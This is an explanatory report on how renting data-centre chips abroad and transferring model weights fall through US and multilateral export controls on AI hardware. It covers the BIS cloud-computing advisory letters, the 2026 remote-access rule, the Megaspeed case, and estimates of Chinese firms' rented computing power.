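# Rented computing power and model weights as gaps in export controls on AI hardware

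## What supplier clubs control and how AI capability moves

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. They cover weapons and dual-use items, which are civilian products that also have military uses. The United States applies them to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and China is the main country it wants to keep those chips from.

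A company that cannot buy these chips may still benefit from them by renting time on them in a data centre in a third country, or by obtaining a finished AI model, which is a file. Export controls developed around physical goods crossing borders, so they are poorly suited to both routes.

### How a supplier club works

An export control by one country does little if the buyer can turn to a supplier in another country. States therefore form supplier clubs, whose members agree, usually without a treaty, to require licences for the same items. The members negotiate a common list, and each writes it into its own law. An exporter applies to its own government, which alone decides whether the sale goes ahead.

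The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. It began work in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, the West's Cold War export control committee. It now has 42 participating states, including Russia but not China. According to its *About Us* page, the dual-use list has nine categories, including electronics and computers, and every transfer remains the "sole responsibility" of the state that makes it.

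The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) dates from 1975, a year after India's first nuclear test showed that technology supplied for peaceful purposes could be used to make a bomb. The group says its 48 participating governments, which have included China since 2004, follow two sets of guidelines, one for items made especially for nuclear use and one for dual-use items.

Seven industrial countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987, which now has 35 partners. Its strictest category includes complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. Partners should refuse nearly all such exports, but the guidelines absolutely forbid only the export of factories for making them.

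All three lists also include software and technology connected with the listed goods, under rules of their own.

None of the clubs can compel a member. The MTCR's *guidelines for transfer* leave the decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government, and the regime cannot verify what partners do. In the NSG and the MTCR, a government that refuses an export notifies the other members, and they should consult it before selling the same item. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* points out that no member can veto another's exports, so a government can still sell what another has refused, though doing so is awkward. Changes to the control lists, however, require consensus, so a single objection, from Russia or anyone else, is enough to keep a new item off.

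After a club agrees on an item, exporters have no new duty until their own government acts, which takes time. In September 2026 the European Commission updated the EU's dual-use list to match decisions that Wassenaar, the NSG and the Australia Group (the club for chemical and biological items) had taken in 2025, along with further commitments that EU states had accepted within Wassenaar. The update added some advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), and the Council and the European Parliament then had two months to examine it. The United Kingdom amends its lists separately. Its government laid new regulations before Parliament on 3 November 2026, planned to take effect on 1 December, according to the official notice reprinted in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026). The work can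 also be split between several bodies within one country. In the United States, the Energy Department, the Commerce Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) share the job of applying the NSG guidelines, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* leaflet.

### One shipment in the language of the law

The national law that matters most for AI chips is American. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

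If a Californian firm sells a server full of AI chips to a data-centre operator in Osaka, shipping it to Japan is an export, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines as a shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner. If the operator later sends the server to India, that is a reexport, a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another (CustomsMobile's *§ 734.14*). If the operator instead sells the server to another firm in Japan, or puts it to a different use there, that is an in-country transfer, which the Bureau's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines as a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. The United States claims authority over all three, even where buyer and seller are both Japanese, because its rules apply to the item wherever it goes.

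A licence is the government's permission for one of these movements. BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications. Under a presumption of denial the applicant should expect a refusal, while case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. In January 2026 BIS moved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to users in China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test samples from each shipment. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States. The applicant must also list remote users who are in, or whose parent company has its headquarters in, China or any of seven other places. A Chinese company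 that wants the same chips for a site outside China still faces a presumption of denial.

Even if the destination raises no objection, an exporter may need a licence because of the buyer or the purpose, according to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). This is called an end-use control. In the Osaka example, the chips need no licence simply to go to Japan, but the sale needs one if the operator is a subsidiary of a company in Beijing. BIS confirmed this in guidance of 31 May 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring explained that the requirement applies to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, wherever that company operates. The clubs have similar controls. The MTCR since 2003 and the NSG since 2004 have asked members to control even unlisted items that may be meant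 for missiles or nuclear explosives.

### Chips, models and how the rules measure a chip

An AI chip is a processor that performs enormous numbers of one simple calculation, multiplying two values and adding the product to a third. The best-known type is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally made for drawing images. A data centre is a building that houses such chips, often many thousands, with the electricity, cooling and fast connections they need to work together.

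Developers use the chips in two stages, training and inference. During training, the chips run a model on a very large body of data and gradually adjust its internal numbers, called model weights, until its outputs improve. The weights and the code that runs them make up a working AI model, and anyone who has the files can copy them. During inference, the chips use the finished weights to compute answers to users' questions. Training a leading model occupies a large number of chips for weeks or months. Answering one question takes far less computing power, but a service with millions of users also needs a large number of chips.

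US rules sort chips mainly by a figure called total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula, which the exporter adds up over all the processing units on a chip:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry usually counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, so without this factor a chip could score higher just by using shorter numbers. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The exporter must also use the figure for "dense" calculations, not the higher "sparse" figure, which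 assumes the chip can skip some of the work.

A data-centre chip falls under the strictest entry on the US list if its TPP is 4,800 or more, which is equivalent to 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also qualifies if its TPP per square millimetre of silicon is at least 5.92, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the control simply by splitting a powerful design into smaller chips.

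Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack containing 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, will do as a worked example. NVIDIA advertises 1,080 petaflops of dense 4-bit performance for the whole rack. Divided by 72, that is 15 petaflops per chip, or 15,000 trillion operations per second, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* page lists the same figure. Since manufacturers already count each multiply-and-add as two operations, the chip's MacTOPS is 7,500:

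TPP = 2 × 7,500 × 4 = 60,000

This figure is a minimum, because a higher result at another bit length would replace it. It is still twelve and a half times the control threshold and nearly three times 21,000, the level below which a chip can qualify for the case-by-case policy on China.

IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* explains that a higher TPP lets a developer train models faster and more cheaply. TPP is convenient for a customs regime because an official can calculate it from a data sheet without knowing anything about the user. But TPP measures speed, and training requires a quantity of computation, which is speed multiplied by time. At its theoretical peak, one GB300 rack performs about 2.8 × 10²⁴ 4-bit operations in thirty days. Real workloads achieve less, but a tenant who has the rack for those thirty days can do as much computation with it as an owner could.

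### Four ways to obtain AI capability

A company can gain AI capability by owning chips, renting them, holding the weights of a finished model, or querying a model through its developer's service. These routes differ in what moves between countries and in who can notice or intervene.

| Route | What crosses a border | Who can see it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own the chips | The chips themselves | Exporter, carrier and customs during the journey; afterwards the owner | The owner; the exporting state can refuse more chips but has no practical way to recall these |
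| Rent the chips | Data and instructions one way, results the other | The provider, which knows the account, the number of chips and the hours | The provider, or a state with authority over it |
| Hold the weights | A set of files | Sender and recipient | The holder alone, once it has a copy |
| Query a model | Questions one way, answers the other | The developer, which can also read the questions | The developer, account by account |

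Export licensing works best when a buyer acquires AI capability by owning the hardware. A server is a physical good with a price and shipping papers, and an official can block its export before it leaves. Once it has arrived, the exporting government depends on the owner's honesty or on an inspection, so it has to exercise nearly all of its control before shipment.

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the rental of raw computing power on which customers run their own software. If the operator in the Osaka example were instead an independent Japanese company, it could install the server in its own hall and sell time on it to a developer in Beijing. The developer could then upload its data, train a model and download the weights without the server leaving the building or changing owner. The provider knows which company opened the account, but that company may be a subsidiary or reseller acting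 for the actual customer. The provider can measure how many chips are busy and for how long, but it usually knows much less about what they are computing.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed rented computing power in its H200 licence conditions of January 2026. The facility that receives the chips must check its customers and limit infrastructure as a service (IaaS), for both training and inference, so that unauthorised parties do not gain access. Because these conditions are part of a licence for goods, they can apply only where the goods need a licence. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, goes further and requires a licence for chips going to foreign data centres that supply Chinese companies with computing power in significant volumes.

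Model weights are sent as data, but the recipient keeps them, as with a chip. The US definition of an export includes a "transmission", so sending a file can count as an export if the rules control that kind of file. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a rule that included a control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, but it never enforced the rule and has since rescinded it. Anyone can download open-weight models, so there is no particular recipient to license. Whoever holds the weights still has to own or rent chips to run the model, though far fewer than were needed to train it.

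Querying a model gives the customer the least. The developer keeps the weights, usually picks the hardware, sees requests as they come in, and can block a user at any time. The customer keeps only the answers, which have some value as training material for a rival model.

Companies can also combine the routes, as the developer in Beijing has done. The operator in Osaka could have stopped the training by closing an account. The developer has since downloaded the model and can run it on chips in China, and nobody in Japan or the United States can take it back.

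Export controls built around shipments are poorly suited to rented computing power. A government decides on a licence once, before an item moves, which suits transfers that nobody can reverse. In a rental, no listed item need move, and the provider oversees the customer's account every day and can close it. Controls would therefore work much better if applied to the provider than to the exporter. But the provider may operate in a state that has never agreed to any common list of dual-use electronics. When BIS tightened its rules in November 2026, it named five countries with a higher than normal risk of chips being diverted, and none of them (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

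## Why renting a chip was not an export

When the developer in Beijing rented time on the server in Osaka, the rental itself required no American licence. This was the general position until November 2026, based on three letters that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote between 2009 and 2014. Each letter answered an enquiry about cloud computing (the supply of computing power or software over a network from machines the customer never handles), and none was about AI chips.

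### The argument step by step

ECRA gives the government power over the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items. The U.S. Code (2020) defines an item as "a commodity, software, or technology", a definition that leaves out services. Technology here means the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, such as a blueprint or an unpublished manual.

An item is exported only if it leaves the country or, in the case of technology and source code (the human-readable form of a program), reaches a foreign person. A cloud customer sends in data and instructions and gets back results, while the chip stays in its rack. If the provider doesn't send the customer any software or know-how either, it has not exported anything.

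Both steps have exceptions. ECRA also calls for control of "specific activities of United States persons, wherever located", and BIS requires licences for some services that help foreign weapons programmes. A service can therefore fall under the regulations, although ordinary computing services did not.

The other exception matters more for chips that are already abroad. An in-country transfer requires only a new end user or end use, so the chip need not move. When a company in Beijing starts renting a server in Osaka, it is unclear whether the end user has changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item, but here the operator in Osaka received the server and the tenant uses it. Even if the operator remains the end user, the end use may have changed. The letters of 2009 and 2014 do not discuss in-country transfers.

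In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a licence requirement for foreign data centres that start supplying Chinese companies on a large scale after the chips have arrived. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) that the rule also contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments. It is therefore still open to argument whether every past rental was lawful.

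### The letters of 2009, 2011 and 2014

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) first received the question in October 2008 and replied on 13 January 2009. According to the enquirer, cloud customers stored data or ran pre-determined programs on a shifting pool of machines. The software they had to download was generally open source, and the provider could not see which application a customer was running.

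On those facts BIS decided that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". But it said that a provider makes an export if it sends the customer software subject to the EAR, unless the software is publicly available. Unpublished manuals, instructions or consulting that teach the customer to use the service count as technology. A US person also needs a licence for any service, including computing, that the person knows will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that the service will assist such work.

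The enquirer also asked whether a provider becomes an exporter when a foreign customer takes the results of its computing out of the United States. Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with the authority to decide on and control what is sent abroad. That authority belongs to a principal party to the deal, meaning one that receives its main benefit. BIS reasoned that the customer benefits most, but "cannot be the exporter because the user is not located in the United States". The provider was not the exporter either, unless it was acting as the customer's agent. Controlled data could therefore leave the country without anyone being legally the exporter.

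BIS already restricted remote access in one part of its rules. License Exception APP let firms export certain computers without individual licences, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, either in person or over a network. BIS held that this condition still applied after a provider put such a computer into a cloud service. It then excused services that spread work over many machines, because nobody could tell which customer was using which machine. That practical reason would not excuse a provider that assigns one customer a particular server.

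The last answer in the 2009 letter was that a provider need not ask customers their nationality. If the provider knew that a customer was involved in certain missile activities, it should consider the customer's location.

The second letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinions* page dates to 11 January 2011, dealt with the provider's own staff. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States normally counts as a "deemed" export to that person's country. The enquirer asked about foreign network administrators who can see technology that customers have stored. BIS answered that a provider is not an exporter and so makes no deemed export. In Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), Clif Burns objected that anyone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology makes a deemed export, even if they are not an exporter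 in the ordinary sense. The objection looks sound. Burns also pointed out that the letter did not address the liability of the customer who stored the data.

Companies had little guidance beyond these letters. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that the EAR did not directly discuss cloud computing and that no other principal US export agency had issued formal guidance on it. An advisory opinion also applies narrowly. BIS warned in the 2009 letter that any change in the facts described might change the obligations.

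The third letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), extended the reasoning from computing power to software. The enquirer wanted to let customers use programs online without downloading them. The programs included encryption software that some foreign government bodies could not receive without a licence. BIS replied that a foreign user of a US server sends data in and gets processed data back, so "there is no export of software" and no basis for requiring a licence. A firm could also send the software to a private operator in most foreign countries, and government customers could use it there without causing a reexport. A foreign ministry could thus use all of the program's functions without the licence it needed to obtain a copy. BIS added that such a service might involve an export of technology, but did not explain when.

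Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called this a literalist view, using Adobe Photoshop as an example. A foreign user who runs the program on an American server can do everything that a user with an installed copy can, perhaps with a slight lag. The blog also warned that if the user is in Iran, the Treasury Department's sanctions office treats the American provider as exporting a service and breaking sanctions, even though BIS sees no export of software. The distinction between items and services therefore applied under the EAR but not throughout US trade law.

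Wiley, a law firm, summarised the position just before it changed in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Foreign customers could use software on a US server without this counting as an export, so long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. The letters of 2009 and 2014 do not mention licence keys, which are covered by separate rules. *U.S. Export Controls on Software License Keys*, by Barnes & Thornburg, explains that BIS now puts a key under the same control as the software or hardware it unlocks.

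### Who the exporter would be

A developer that rents whole servers and installs its own software differs from the customer in the 2009 letter, who ran pre-determined programs on a shared pool. The provider knows exactly which machines the developer has, so BIS's practical reason for excusing pooled services does not apply. The main finding still does, because the machines do not go to the developer.

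If the servers are in California and the tenant is in Beijing, the chips have not left the United States. Only the results leave, and under the 2009 reasoning the tenant is the principal party to that movement but cannot be the exporter. If the servers are in Osaka, the American seller exported them when it shipped them to the operator. The later rental has no exporter, and at most the operator has made an in-country transfer, the point the letters did not address.

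A tenant also needs a password, which raises the question of whether supplying one is itself an export. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.19 Transfer of access information* (2016), a person who hands over access information, knowing that it will release controlled technology or software, needs the same permission as for handing over the technology or software itself. That provision does not mention hardware, but the later rule on licence keys does, and a password to a rented server has much the same function as a licence key to one. Even so, Wiley concluded that before November 2026 US export controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves would have needed a licence.

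BIS decided in 2014 that nobody exports software when a customer subscribes to a hosted version of it. The answer changes if the subscriber has to install part of the software. A provider in the United States that offers a controlled desktop program alongside its website exports that program each time someone abroad downloads it. The provider would also export any unpublished technical manual it sent, or a key that let the customer run a copy at home.

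**A user querying a model.** BIS did not consider this case in any of the three letters. The 2014 letter is again the closest, since the user sends a question and gets an answer while the weights stay on the developer's server. By that letter's reasoning, the developer exports neither the weights nor the code.

The model's answer is harder to classify. If it explained how to produce a controlled item, using unpublished information, the text could fall within the definition of technology. BIS's remark that a hosted service may involve an export of technology would then apply. Who the exporter would be is less clear. Under the 2009 reasoning, it would be the foreign user, who benefits most from the answer, except that a user abroad is ruled out. But BIS was considering a provider that could not see the customer's application and merely carried the results. A model developer runs the application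 and its system writes the answer, so the developer would find it much harder to argue that it was not involved. A developer in the United States would probably be the exporter.

### Whether rental is a loophole or the safer channel

Many members of Congress regard this result as a loophole. On 12 January 2026, the House debated the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS explicit power over remote access. Representative Huizenga of Michigan said "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either", and the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) contains no speech against the bill. Senator McCormick, who introduced a Senate version, said that under existing law BIS had "no authority to require a license" when foreign actors train models on such chips remotely, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces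 Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

Judged by harm alone, there is a strong case for treating renting and buying chips alike, because a military planner or weapons designer needs the chips' output and gains little from having them in the building. But renting and buying do not necessarily need the same controls. Representative Baumgartner of Washington made the more careful claim that if the United States can prohibit the export of a technology, remote access to it should also be "subject to control". That leaves room for licences and conditions, whereas Huizenga's slogan suggests a ban.

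Researchers who study computing power as a regulatory tool have argued that remote access to chips is easier to control than their export. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government make cloud providers verify their customers' identities, as banks do. They argued that this would be more precise than limiting chip purchases, because a regulator could control how much computing power a customer gets and suspend access at any time. Heim, Tim Fist, Egan and colleagues developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which describes providers as intermediaries between the state and AI developers. Providers could keep records, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. Heim and his colleagues argued that providers can tell whether a customer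 is running large-scale training or inference, and how much computing power it has used, mostly from information they already have and without reading confidential data.

Neither paper recommends leaving rental unregulated. Egan and Heim wanted customer checks partly to close gaps in the export controls. Their argument supports supervised rental, but under the 2009 letter a provider did not have to ask where its customers came from. For most of the following years, American providers could cut a customer off but had little duty under export law to find out whether they should.

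If a Chinese company that BIS will not allow to own the chips cannot rent them either, it has to use weaker chips, smuggle better ones or go without. A rental is easier to end than a sale, but that is a reason to permit the rental only if the government is willing to allow the company some access in the first place. BIS has been willing to allow some access to the H200 since January 2026. For customers who qualify for that access, supervised rental has an advantage over a sale, because the provider could cut them off if US policy changed.

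The effect of cutting off a customer's access depends on what the customer is doing. A company that serves its users from rented chips loses the service when the provider closes its account, at least until it finds other chips. A company training a model loses only the work still to be done, so the provider has to notice the training before the customer downloads the finished weights. If the customer has divided its work among several providers, each sees only part of it.

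The argument for rental is weakest when the provider is in a foreign country that does not require it to check its customers. The provider can still supervise them, but it earns money from them and has no duty to look closely. The US government has no right to read the provider's records and cannot order it to end a contract. Rental therefore makes supervision easier only for the provider, and Washington benefits only if it can persuade or compel the provider to act.

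The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) influences data centres mainly through the supply of chips. It can make customer checks a condition of the licence before the hardware leaves, as it did for the H200, or threaten to withhold later shipments. In November 2026, it told data centres already supplying Chinese companies on a large scale to obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that plans to buy the next generation of chips, but much less so for one that already has all the chips it needs.

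## How much computing power restricted firms have rented abroad

Chinese AI developers rent foreign computing power on a large scale, but nobody has measured the total. Most published estimates are close to the equivalent of one million H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers commonly use as a unit. These estimates often combine activities that the law treats differently.

Before November 2026, a Chinese customer could generally rent chips from an independent company abroad without a US licence. But a Chinese firm's foreign subsidiary needs a licence to buy chips, as BIS confirmed in May 2026. Smuggling means bringing chips into China without the required licence. All three can begin with a little-known company in Southeast Asia ordering a large number of servers.

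### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, is the best-known case, and it is still unclear which of these activities it was engaged in.

The Office of Senator Cotton (2025) described Megaspeed as a spin-off of 7Road, which the senator called a Chinese government-owned cloud company, though 7Road is better known for online games. Cotton was relying on a press investigation rather than an agency's finding. The sellers needed licences if Megaspeed's ultimate parent was still in China when the chips were shipped, but probably not if the spin-off had cut that tie.

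Megaspeed's purchases are better documented. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that in mid-2024 the company was about to buy $2 billion of Nvidia technology over the following year, and that it had close ties to Chinese technology firms. Nvidia says it banned all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. But according to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) took these figures from a Bloomberg investigation, which also found that the count Nvidia had given US officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 too low.

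The later imports do not prove that Nvidia broke its own ban, because a buyer that Nvidia has cut off may still find another seller. Nvidia supplies server makers, which sell to data centres directly or through intermediaries, as Fortune (2025) explained in a report on a different case.

It is also unclear where all the chips are. US officials noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres could hold, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia told Bloomberg in November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything in place. A month later it said it had checked more warehouses containing the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips it found there. Nvidia had also told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, and two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

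Some evidence points towards China, though chips waiting in a warehouse would be an innocent explanation for the gap. In a 2024 presentation to investors, Megaspeed said it had built a very large cluster in an unnamed "specific area". Investigators then found a Chinese company with the same branding advertising jobs near a Shanghai site for work on restricted Nvidia chips, according to Crypto News Navigator. This evidence is suggestive, but it does not show that any particular chip is in Shanghai.

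McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed is suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies. If the chips were in Malaysia and Megaspeed was not Chinese-owned, such rentals were probably lawful at the time. The customers could also have used chips smuggled to Shanghai, in which case the offence would be the shipment.

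The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, federal agents inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, then one of its executives. Local law enforcement officers took part in the visit, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments disclosed all this in November 2026. They promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which stops short of alleging a crime, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026).

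Singapore's police have confirmed that they are investigating "suspected breaches of our domestic laws", according to CryptoRank's *Nvidia client Megaspeed investigated in Singapore for export violations*. They also detained Alice Huang in 2025. Conduct that breaks Singaporean law does not necessarily break American export rules, so a conviction in Singapore might not settle whether those rules were broken. Malaysia's trade ministry said it had seen no clear evidence of violations. The public record therefore shows large purchases and a serious discrepancy in the chip counts, but it does not establish smuggling or unlawful rental.

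### Other arrangements in Southeast Asia

The evidence of lawful rental is stronger elsewhere. In March 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data centre. AI servers commonly hold eight chips each, which would make about 2,400 chips. The Wall Street Journal reported the rental that June and found no apparent breach of any law, according to Asia Times. The Malaysian government said it was verifying the report, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

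The Chinese company INF Tech rented a similar number, 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips, through a data centre in Indonesia. The count comes from the blog of Introl, a data-centre contractor, which is a weak source by itself. But researchers at the newsletter ChinaTalk also treat INF Tech as one of the few cases with a confirmed number of chips.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has planned on a much larger scale. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* describes a plan for the cloud company Aolani to buy and operate the chips for ByteDance. The headline is misleading, because Aolani said it was then running only about $100 million worth of hardware. At the deal's implied price per chip, that would be roughly 1,400 chips, or 4 per cent of the total.

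Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in foreign-owned data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to TechSpot, which cites Financial Times interviews with people who had direct knowledge of the work. TechSpot says the firms technically complied with US rules. The sources described a steady shift abroad from April 2025, when Nvidia's sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for China, ended.

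Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, is harder to classify. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably for training. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he said this broke US export rules. Acquiring servers without a licence would break the rules, whether the servers went to China or to a Moonshot subsidiary elsewhere, but using chips in Thailand probably would not if an independent operator had bought them lawfully. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. CTV News reported at the time that BIS was investigating whether firms like Moonshot had obtained access to chips illegally.

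Purchases by subsidiaries are the least documented of the three activities. US officials spent months examining whether Chinese firms had used foreign subsidiaries to obtain advanced chips, but the public evidence consists mostly of accusations and ownership links and includes no count of chips. Even at a very large site, it can be hard to identify who owns the chips. *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, uses satellite images and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of a campus in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, at 584,000 H100-equivalents. It lists the owner of the chips as unknown. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) connects the campus's operator, DayOne, with China mainly through ByteDance, but this connection does not show whether ByteDance owns chips at the campus, rents them, or uses only some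 of them.

### Estimates of the total

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the most detailed estimate. Its unit, the H100-equivalent, is a chip's peak speed on 8-bit calculations divided by an H100's. Like TPP, this measure ignores memory and software, so it understates the usefulness of chips such as the H20, which is slow at arithmetic but well suited to running models that answer users' questions.

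| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |

Remote access is the largest single source, at about 36 per cent of the 2.8 million total. Chips inside China account for about 1.8 million, so on these figures foreign data centres increased the computing power available to Chinese firms by more than half.

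ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated the remote figure with a Monte Carlo simulation. This method repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain input from a plausible range and adds up the results. The inputs were known or reported clusters, including projects by ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, and ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. Zakaria then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered access. The spread of results shows how uncertain the inputs make the total, but the simulation cannot correct a bad guess about the multiplier.

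The row for remote access also includes clusters that Chinese companies built for themselves abroad, so it covers more than lawful rental. Some of the chips in those clusters may belong under subsidiary purchases.

A second ChinaTalk analyst, Nick Corvino, instead estimated how much computing power China's AI industry needs. *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* also arrives at about 2.8 million, and the two analysts did not compare numbers until they had finished. The agreement gives some support to the total but very little to the remote share, because a lower figure for rental and a higher one for smuggling would produce the same total. Corvino also acknowledged that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

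Cassia King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried instead to set lower and upper bounds. She added up reported deals to get a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents. For the upper bound, she started with the roughly 20 million sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. She subtracted sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services, then the capacity that leading US AI developers use, and after further adjustments was left with about 9 million. That is the most Chinese customers could conceivably rent, and King considers the lower figure much more likely if the reports are accurate. Even the lower figure may be too high if some of the reported chips have not been installed, as happened with Aolani.

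Forecasts differ on how much foreign capacity matters. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that computing power rented abroad makes up 23 per cent of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32 per cent in 2027. The first figure is well below the 36 per cent that ChinaTalk's calculation implies. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that puts remote access at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast dates from October, before the new US rule.

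Garcia Herrero looked at who owns and occupies data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. She estimates that 32 per cent of live capacity there is linked to China, or 63 per cent if every unknown tenant is Chinese. But a link through ownership does not mean the customers are Chinese, and the figures cover data centres in general, not only those with AI chips.

The largest disagreement is over smuggling. Based on its data, the research firm SemiAnalysis says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If those chips provide as much computing power per watt as Epoch AI estimates for the Johor campus, they would amount to about 1.85 million H100-equivalents. That is four times ChinaTalk's central estimate for smuggled chips and above the top of its range. The total would be lower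 if the chips were older and less efficient. SemiAnalysis also wrote months after ChinaTalk, so some of the difference may be real growth in the number of smuggled chips.

Documented schemes show that smuggling happens, but its scale is very uncertain. News of a single alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China led Zakaria to raise his estimate of smuggling in 2025 alone by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

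Estimates of remote access would fall if announced clusters were never built, or if Megaspeed's missing chips were found in China and counted as smuggled instead. Chinese firms may also use part of their foreign capacity to serve customers outside China. ByteDance, for example, earns about a quarter of its revenue abroad and would need computing power there even if it could buy any chip at home. Little is known about the Chinese customers of smaller cloud companies, and better information about them could raise the estimates.

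Cloud providers could answer much of this question from their own records. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their computing power serves firms headquartered in China, and none would answer. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that Washington may have left cloud access unregulated partly to see what Chinese technology companies are doing. King's research casts doubt on this explanation because, as far as she knows, the providers do not give the government these figures either.

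### What losing access does to Chinese developers

A million rented chips would matter less if they could not be used for training. Zakaria argued that the delay in sending data between China and a distant data centre probably rules out large-scale training. A reader replied that the delay should not prevent training, and that China's limits on exporting its users' data are the bigger obstacle. The reader's argument is stronger, because the heavy data traffic during training passes between chips in the same building. A developer can deliver the data once, even by plane, and collect the weights at the end. The Financial Times reports on Alibaba and ByteDance also suggest that firms were already training abroad.

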